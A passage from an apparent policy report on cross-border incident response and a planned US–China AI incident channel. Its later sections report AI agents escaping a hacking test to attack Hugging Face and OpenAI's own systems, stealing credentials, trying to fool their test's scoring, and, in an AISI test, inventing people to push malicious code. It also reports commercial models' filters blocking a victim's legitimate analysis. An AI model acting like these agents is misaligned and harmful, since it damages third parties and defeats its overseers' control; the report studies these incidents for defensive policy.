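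The group also never established who was responsible. Conficker's first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, apparently to spare Ukrainian computers, which suggested an author in Eastern Europe. Some experts suspected a state because the worm was so sophisticated. The fake antivirus software suggested criminals, though some thought it might be a diversion. In June 2011 Ukraine's security service announced raids on a gang it suspected of using Conficker to steal banking details, but the gang could have rented access from the worm's author. The technicians had organised themselves and started blocking the worm's domain names about ten weeks after it appeared, but after more than two years they still could not prove that no state was involved.

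### Suspicion and suspensions

The American and Chinese national teams have communicated directly, but their contact has depended on political relations. In June 2013 Huang Chengqing, director of the Chinese team, CNCERT, told the newspaper China Daily that his team had received 32 cases from the United States in four months and had handled most of them promptly. He complained that Americans publicly accused China over incidents they had never reported to CNCERT. That same month, the United States and Russia agreed to regular exchanges between their national teams, as part of a wider arrangement that included a hotline.

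The American and Chinese sides now accuse each other publicly. CISA, which absorbed the American national team, signed the 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon. In December 2024 CNCERT said it suspected a US intelligence agency of attacking two Chinese organisations. A technician who answers a request from the other side has to consider whether the reply will be used as evidence in a later accusation.

FIRST has had to exclude some members altogether. It suspended China's Huawei in September 2019, four months after the US government restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei. FIRST is incorporated in the United States, and it was unclear whether information that members shared might count as a restricted technology export, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019).

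Huawei lost access to the specialist groups and the automated malware platform. FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with both Huawei and the US Commerce Department, as FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reported. TechNode (2019) warned that the suspension could endanger Huawei's many users worldwide, including those in countries that had no quarrel with China.

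After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. These included RU-CERT and the Russian central bank's team, according to CovertAction Magazine, an outlet hostile to US foreign policy that portrays FIRST as a tool of the US government. Sanctions probably played a part. Droz said the following year that sanctions often prevented responders from working together, and that FIRST had no members in certain countries because of them.

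Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision damaged trust between experts and harmed the whole industry. The company is right that the suspensions make joint work on criminal attacks harder, but members had reason to fear that a Russian team could pass details of Ukrainian weaknesses to military hackers. Uren (2025) reports that the think tank CNA found three Russian security firms, including Kaspersky, had grown closer to the state since the invasion. This makes the fear more reasonable, although it does not show that any of them leaked information from FIRST. Exclusion from international forums may have pushed the firms closer to their government.

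The division has lasted. TF-CSIRT, a network of response teams, suspended RU-CERT's accreditation four days after the invasion of Ukraine, and its European directory still listed the team as suspended in August 2026. Meanwhile, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has brought its response centre into FIRST. Russian teams can still write to foreign counterparts directly or through the UN points-of-contact directory, but they have fewer opportunities to build the trust that makes a quick answer likely.

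Governments could reduce the legal part of this problem by exempting information about incidents from export controls and sanctions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, made a similar exception for some technical information in 2017. However, that exception does not override a country's sanctions against a particular company.

### The norm on response teams and the role of security services

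Under one of the 11 voluntary norms in the 2015 UN report, states should not harm the computer systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious international activity. The two rules are linked because a team that took part in attacks could hardly expect others to leave it alone. In 2021 the UN experts suggested that governments publicly promise not to use their teams for such activity and clarify how the teams' work differs from other government functions.

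The norm does not require a team to answer requests or to be independent of its country's intelligence agencies. Each government also decides for itself which teams are "authorised". An attack on or by a response team may be as hard to attribute as any other.

Several countries place their national team inside a security service. Britain once had one government team inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and another inside MI5, its domestic security service, according to a reader's comment on DShield's *SQL Slammer Clean-up*. Britain's present team, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ. Russia's National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents belongs to the FSB. A service with secret information can respond quickly and may recognise an intruder that a civilian team would not. But it may prefer to keep watching the intruder, or keep quiet about a software flaw that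 its own hackers use.

A foreign team must therefore assume that hackers working for the other government could read its message. The amber label would not prevent this, because a response team inside an intelligence service belongs to the same organisation as the spies. New America, an American think tank, lists options that include formalising a national team's relationship with intelligence and police agencies or separating it from them. Separation would reassure foreign teams somewhat, though a government could still order a civilian team to hand over its files. Senders can protect themselves better by choosing what to reveal. A guilty government would learn little from the addresses and times of an attack except that somebody had noticed it, but a full copy of the victim's disk could help its hackers break in again.

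### Finding a common attacker

Response teams are well placed to discover that the same attacker has hit two rival states, because neither state has to accuse the other before the teams compare technical records. The most useful match would be something that only one group controls, such as a server or an encryption key, as it is when security firms cluster attacks. In the exchange above, the machine in the third country linked the intrusions at the power company and the two hospitals before anyone knew who the intruder was.

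Even a strong match would not rule out state involvement. Russia's military launched NotPetya, which damaged the Russian oil company Rosneft, and a government could stage an attack on its own hospitals to avoid suspicion. Investigators would have to look at how the attacker treated each victim. If the attacker demanded money from both and caused the rival serious losses, a criminal gang would become much more likely.

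The rival's team would also have to admit that its country had been a victim, which it may not want to do while the two governments are in dispute. Each team could instead send a neutral country's team a list of the addresses it was attacked from, and the neutral team would tell them only which addresses were on both lists. Conficker's sinkholes are a partial precedent because competing companies trusted Georgia Tech with their records, but China did not join that arrangement.

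The technicians would then have to tell their leaders in time. Many researchers recognised the danger of Conficker in December 2008 and January 2009, but members of the American national team did not join the working group's mailing list until mid-March. The US government heard about the worm mainly through personal contacts. Participants also complained to The Rendon Group that officials had repeated their research in classified briefings without naming the source. One warned that a finding repeated this way can come back looking like independent confirmation, so two rival governments might both blame a gang based on one technician's first guess.

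## Hotlines between rivals and the US–China AI incident channel

Technicians in two rival countries may work out that a criminal or a runaway AI agent caused an incident, but their leaders also need a way to tell each other. An incident channel, or hotline, is a standing line that two governments can use to notify or question each other. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the best-known one in 1963. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI incidents but have not said publicly how it will work.

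### What a hotline can carry

Suppose the intruder at the power company is an AI agent that escaped from a test at a company in the rival state. The two governments could send four kinds of message over a hotline.

| Message | In the power company's case | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The rival warns that a company has lost control of an agent that may have reached the grid | Search for the agent before suspecting an attack |
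| Question | The victim asks who was using certain network addresses on a certain night | Investigate, refuse or ignore it |
| Denial | The rival replies that its government is not responsible | Very little, unless it already trusts the sender |
| Evidence | The rival sends the times, the addresses and traces of the agent's activity | Compare them with the power company's logs |

A notice from the rival can save the most time because it may arrive before the victim has found the intruder, but the rival can send it only if it knows the agent has escaped. A question from the victim works even if the rival has noticed nothing. Evidence takes longer to assemble, but the victim can test it without trusting the sender.

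An admission is more believable than a denial because it hurts the government that makes it. A government that admits an AI agent run by one of its companies broke into a foreign power grid invites claims for damages and questions about how it supervises that company. A government that ordered the break-in might still accept those consequences to avoid blame for a deliberate attack.

### From missile accidents to hacking

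During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Washington in readable form. The direct link that opened in August 1963 used a teleprinter rather than a telephone. Written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give the recipient time to think. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

The link was useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to the scene. He used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the flight, so the message only had to explain its purpose.

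In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. This promise is the closest precedent for a warning about a runaway AI system, because it covers events that neither government ordered.

Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres followed in 1988, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers staff them day and night and exchange standard notices about events such as missile tests. Leaders do not have to approve each message, and staff who handle routine notices every week know what to do with an unusual one.

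Even a correct notice can fail if it does not reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the information had not reached the radar crew.

The United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents in June 2013. They agreed to exchange information between their response teams, send urgent notices through the risk reduction centres, and set up a phone line between senior security officials. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message did not shorten recognition time, because the administration had already accused Russia publicly.

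US officials described Russia's answer as noncommittal. Russian officials later proposed publishing the full correspondence, which they said had continued until January 2017, but the United States did not agree. The line worked technically, but the two governments later disagreed about whether Russia had answered properly.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China created a cyber hotline in September 2015. The two governments promised to answer each other's requests about cybercrime promptly, and ministers could use the hotline if there were problems with a request. The ministers' talks lapsed after October 2017, and there is no well-documented case of the hotline helping in a serious incident.

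China's record in military crises is worse. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet and landed on the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take his calls even though the two presidents already had a hotline, agreed in 1998.

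On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China said it was a civilian weather balloon blown off course. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. If the balloon had strayed by accident, an early notice with its flight data would have been China's best chance of convincing others.

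One possible explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak for the country until senior leaders have decided on a position. Chinese officials have also worried that reliable crisis lines would make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. More reliable equipment would not solve either problem, but giving officers advance permission to acknowledge a message might help with the first.

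Hostile governments do sometimes answer hotline calls. India and Pakistan have a line between their directors general of military operations, whose staff normally speak every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's director general called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing within two hours. But when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, India took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning. A government may be quicker to use a hotline to end a fight than to admit an embarrassing accident.

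### The September 2026 agreement

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but the talks did not continue. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The official Chinese account, republished in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI but not the proposal. The talks did not cover US chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed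 an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to give up an advantage in the AI race to discuss accidents.

Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reports that by the next day Bessent had told CNBC that both sides had accepted a hotline or "incident line". But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. China's foreign ministry referred questions about it to other departments, and the commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held their first formal dialogue on AI.

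After the summit, both governments announced the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
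| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but China kept "AI" in its own statement. The difference may not matter, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Negotiators would still need to make sure that the American wording did not limit the channel to the most advanced models, since a fairly ordinary agent can also damage a power grid.

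ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Neither statement explains how the military line and the AI channel would work together, although an incident involving a military AI system could concern both.

### What the governments have left open

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He said the AI dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

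A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not define a reportable incident or specify who would staff the channel and what should follow an alert. Agreements on nuclear accidents and missile tests settle similar questions. After the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A 1988 US–Soviet agreement covers notice of missile tests.

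| Question | The AI channel so far | A nuclear or missile precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, with no published definition | Releases of radiation that could affect safety in another country (1986 convention) |
| Who answers? | Not announced | Duty officers working day and night (risk reduction centres) |
| How fast? | Promptly, with no published deadline | At least 24 hours before a test launch (1988 agreement) |
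| What happens next? | Not announced | The sender should answer follow-up questions promptly (1986 convention) |

The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. Huxiu cites American reports that the channel would handle only incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as an AI system causing destruction outside human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, leaks of dangerous technology or attacks on critical infrastructure. A high threshold would prevent a flood of minor alerts, but the effects of an escaped agent may look minor for the first few hours. By the time officials were sure an incident was serious, the other government might already suspect an attack.

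It is also unclear who would decide whether an incident qualified. Huxiu argues that China does not want the United States to write the definition alone. In practice, each government would decide what to send, because the other could not demand a notice about an accident it did not know about. A joint list of examples would still give the officials on duty less to argue about.

Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republishes a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. People on the Chinese side of the negotiations told its author that time had been short in September and that the two governments would discuss specifics in November. The commentary calls for a common scale of AI risks and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what consequences a government should face if it fails to comply. Those consequences would be difficult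 to enforce, since a government could claim that a company had not told it about an incident.

Bessent's account also leaves out questions from victims. According to EconoTimes, he described each government warning the other about incidents involving its own models. A victim also needs to be able to ask questions, because it may not know whose model attacked it. If the model is free to download, its developer may not know who was running it.

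### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. The day after the meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

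*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, which may be the same commitment. The leaders did not agree about wider rules. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

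The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is not clear whether the formal dialogue met as planned. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. By early December, neither government had announced any decision on the channel's threshold, staff, deadlines or follow-up, or said that the line was working. The leaders next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

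### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, two days before Bessent presented his proposal, CNN reported that an AI chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. This happened that spring, during the US–Iran conflict. According to Huxiu's retelling, an intelligence analyst with US special operations forces used the chatbot while studying a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report falsely said that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran.

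TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to two sources who spoke to CNN, military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials found that AI had generated at least part of the report. Huxiu writes that the military called off the operation after a senior analyst recognised that the claim was baseless. The account depends on CNN's anonymous sources, because the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

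Only timing connects the episode to the agreement. Huxiu's summary presents the episode as the direct cause, but the article acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. Four months before CNN's report, Trump and Xi had already agreed to discuss AI. American officials may have known about the near-miss by then, so it could have influenced them privately, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

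An AI incident channel might not have prevented the boarding either. The officers planning it did not know that an AI had made an error, so they had no AI incident to report. They could have asked China about the cargo, but would have had little reason to believe a denial. The operation was stopped because a person checked the evidence. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States could have used the channel to explain the mistake, though the planned line between the two militaries would have been at least as useful.

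### Speed, habit and the risk of silence

The strongest reason to have a channel is that it can save hours while a government decides whether to retaliate. Officials would not have to find the right contact, agree on a secure connection or confirm that the caller speaks for the other government. The UN directory offers some of this, but its contacts may lack the authority to help in a crisis between two major powers.

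Regular use may matter even more. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Routine notices about minor incidents would show each side how the other writes, how long it takes to reply and whether its claims prove correct. This supports a low threshold for sending notices, at least on an ordinary working-level line, with a separate way to mark the few messages that leaders must see at once.

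China's past silence is the most serious objection. A channel that depends on a minister answering the phone could fail when the two countries most need it. The risk reduction centres suggest a better design, in which officers on permanent duty acknowledge every message without waiting for a political decision. Acknowledging a message would not mean accepting the sender's account, so it would be easier for a government to authorise in advance. Frequent tests would show whether each side was still staffing the channel.

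In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the US and China lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. Either side could therefore still mistake a technical event for an attack. Joint exercises would help to find such gaps. The two countries could start with a fictional scenario in which an AI agent escapes from a company and damages hospitals in both countries.

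American and Chinese security experts have gone further and called for a military hotline to help keep either side from mistaking accidental or unauthorised AI activity for a deliberate attack, TechSpot reports. Neither government has publicly endorsed it. A military line would reach commanders faster than one run by the US Treasury, but it would be poorly suited to questions about a private company's agent. If duty officers could pass messages between the two lines, the sender would not have to classify an incident before knowing its cause.

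### What an AI incident notice could contain

A useful first notice has to be short enough to send before the investigation is complete. The 1986 nuclear convention asks for the time, place and nature of an accident, its known or assumed cause and its likely development, with updates later. Adapted to AI, the list might include:

- when the incident began and whether it is continuing
- what kind of system was involved and which organisation was running it
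- the suspected cause, such as a failed test or criminal misuse, and how confident the sender is
- whether any government agency was using or directing the system
- which networks and countries it may have reached
- indicators of compromise that the recipient can check
- what the sender has done to stop it
- whom to contact and when to expect the next update

An incident in Australia shows how the list would work. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government server instead, the US government could have sent China the times and network addresses and explained that a company had been running a test. Chinese technicians could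 have compared those details with their own logs the same day.

The notice would give China information about American weaknesses, such as which company had lost control of a model. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. In the Australian example, the first notice could leave out how the model worked and how it got past its restrictions, since China would not need either detail to find the intrusion. But if the same flaw could let other agents escape, the sender would have to weigh the harm a fuller warning might prevent against the help it might give attackers.

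A government could also lie. It might blame its own attack on a runaway agent, or send a false warning so that the rival wastes time searching the wrong network. Indicators of compromise help expose a false warning, because the rival can check them. They are less useful for exposing a false explanation, since a state attacker could supply real addresses and still lie about the reason for the intrusion.

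As a partial safeguard, the sender could attach digital fingerprints of the agent's records to its first notice and later let an expert both sides accept see the records. The fingerprints would reveal later changes but not records that were false from the start, so the expert would also need copies from someone outside the sender's government, such as the AI developer or the compute provider.

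## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

A government can warn a rival about a runaway AI agent only after someone notices that it has escaped. In July 2026, OpenAI took about 11 days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents had left the environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Some records of their actions are unreliable, but both companies have published detailed timelines, so outsiders can measure this delay more precisely than they can for most attacks by states.

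### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The times of the first and last actions come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* by the security expert Schneier (2026). Most of the other times come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since the first action |
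|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | They obtain data from Hugging Face's own servers | 2 days |
| 13 July, 14:14 | They take their last action as Hugging Face cuts them off | 4½ days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | 7 days |
| 16 or 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | 7 to 8 days |
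| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems | 10 days |
| 20 July | The companies realise they are investigating the same attacker | 11 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible | 12 days |

OpenAI has given two dates for its inquiry, so the actual date is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's August talk at a security conference. OpenAI's later report gives 17 July.

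Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by 13 July, and by 16 July it knew that AI agents had done the hacking. It still did not know what kind of actor was responsible, because a spy agency, a criminal gang or a careless developer could run such agents. The agents were not identified as OpenAI's until 20 July, about 11 days after their first action and nine days after they first took data from Hugging Face's servers. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

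The public explanation then came within a day. Governments often take months to accuse another state after identifying it as the attacker, but here the responsible party named itself and had no secret sources to protect.

The delay also hurt OpenAI, which had kept the hacking test running. On 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had recognised its own agents in Hugging Face's disclosure three days earlier, it could have stopped the test in time.

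### Two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face could see what the attacker did because it had its own server logs and, while stopping the intrusion, had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used. It knew which credentials (passwords and access keys) they had stolen, but not which model powered the agents, who was running them or what task they had been given.

Some clues pointed away from an ordinary criminal or spy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) noted that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a tool for security research. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to concern hacking tests for AI models, which would be an odd choice for a thief. Hugging Face also found the name of an internal OpenAI server during its investigation. Asking OpenAI about that name might have settled the matter, although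 a careful investigator would have had to consider whether someone had planted it.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It held the agents' instructions and transcripts of their work, but nobody there had connected them with Hugging Face. Its staff had also had earlier warnings:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
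- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Both alerts came before the July attack on Hugging Face began, so they could not have revealed it. Either one could have prompted OpenAI to watch the test more closely, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

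In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents had already hijacked user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site in May. OpenAI's report also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials that month. The company has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, so it is reasonable to measure the delay from July. Even so, the May activity shows that Hugging Face had gone longer than 11 days without learning that agents misusing its platform were OpenAI's.

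### How the companies found the match

On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on a third company's platform. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own attacker had stolen them.

The matching credentials did not prove there was only one attacker, since two intruders can steal the same credentials. The companies then found two more matches. Both investigations had turned up the same account on the third company's platform, and Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server. Together, the three matches are hard to explain without a common attacker.

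This was a simple case of shared evidence. OpenAI asked for help before it knew it had anything to confess. Hugging Face could check the details of OpenAI's account against its own records, so it did not have to take them on trust.

The exchange could probably have happened several days sooner. By 16 July Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise, but its disclosure did not include them. The company could have sent the major AI developers digital fingerprints of the stolen credentials, which would have let them search their records without seeing the credentials. But an attacker who was still active might then have learned what Hugging Face had found.

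OpenAI had even more reason to look, because when it contacted Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July, it was running a hacking test with large numbers of AI agents, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by AI agents. Yet OpenAI wrote as a worried customer. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

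OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its monitoring did raise an alert about misbehaving agents on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing linked it to Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's answer whom the agents had attacked.

### Suspicion without a suspect

Nobody appears to have publicly blamed a state during the five days between the two companies' announcements. Hugging Face said it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. Both possibilities suggested a person misusing someone else's model, but the attack actually came from a developer's own test. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the attack as a preview of what government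 hackers and cybercriminals would do with such tools.

Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He gives no evidence for this hypothetical, but much of what went well in July depended on goodwill between two American companies. OpenAI was already a customer and contacted Hugging Face without hesitation. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

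If the developer had been Chinese, it might have asked its government what to do, or kept quiet, when it found an American company's credentials in its agents' files. Hugging Face might have taken the name of a Chinese server as evidence of a state attack. The planned US–China channel could not have carried a warning before 20 July, when the developer learned what its agents had done.

Governments played little visible part. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July, including the FBI, according to Reuters. The FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Investigators may have been working in private, but both companies say they linked the intrusion to OpenAI themselves. The police might have identified OpenAI first if they had asked every large AI developer to check its recent hacking tests,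 but they would have had to suspect that such a test was responsible.

### When safety filters block the victim

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack because people could not quickly read more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. To find out what the intruder had done, the analysts had to give the models real attack commands. The models' safety filters blocked many of these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

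Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The filters hindered the investigation but do not explain why recognition took 11 days. By 16 July Hugging Face had already worked out much of what the intruder had done, and the decisive evidence was at OpenAI, so a better commercial model could not have supplied it. The filters would be a bigger problem for a hospital or a small power company, which might not have the computers or staff to run a large model itself.

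Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the attack, but nobody put the signals together while it was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI has given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. That will help Hugging Face respond to a future attack, but other likely victims would need the same access before they are attacked, because checking an applicant takes time that a victim may not have.

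### The British institute's faster alarm

A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. AISI recognised the cause much faster because the first warning came from its own machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

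On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found the attack on the software project. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By comparison, OpenAI's responders began stopping their test about five and a half hours after their alert on 19 July.

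| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 9 July | 25 July |
| Operator's own alert | 19 July | 28 July |
| From alert to stopping the test | Began after 5½ hours | Finished within 1 hour |
| How the operator learned of harm to others | From the victim | From its own records |

AISI took longer than the hour to recognise the activity. The agents had started acting against outsiders on 25 July, and nobody at the institute noticed for up to three days. A less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. AISI admits that its monitoring was general-purpose and detected the activity only afterwards, and it is now building a system to monitor tests as they run.

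The people the agents targeted had no access to AISI's records. The software maintainer could see that the code was suspicious but had no way to know that it came from a test. AISI later informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved.

AISI is part of the British government, so this is a borderline no-state incident. No official ordered the attacks, but a state can be legally responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions. If the targets had been in a rival country, investigators there who traced the agents would have found a British government computer. Even a quick and true explanation from London would have matched what a guilty government would say.

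Such incidents are unlikely to remain rare. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

### METR and Redwood Research's inquiry

OpenAI, which was responsible for the attack, gave its own account of it. On 29 July it agreed to an outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigation's terms and findings.

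| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
| Time on site | Six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers |
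| Off limits | The model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove anything non-public, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms |

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and began with about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied over a thousand more. To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

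Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the hacking test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Both companies had said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce answers. This correction would have been unlikely if the inquiry had existed only to endorse OpenAI's account.

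#### Objections to the terms

The inquiry's most serious weakness is its narrow scope. It did not cover OpenAI's response, the company's safeguards, the events in May or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators therefore could not explain why OpenAI took 11 days to recognise its own agents. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they did not see before publication.

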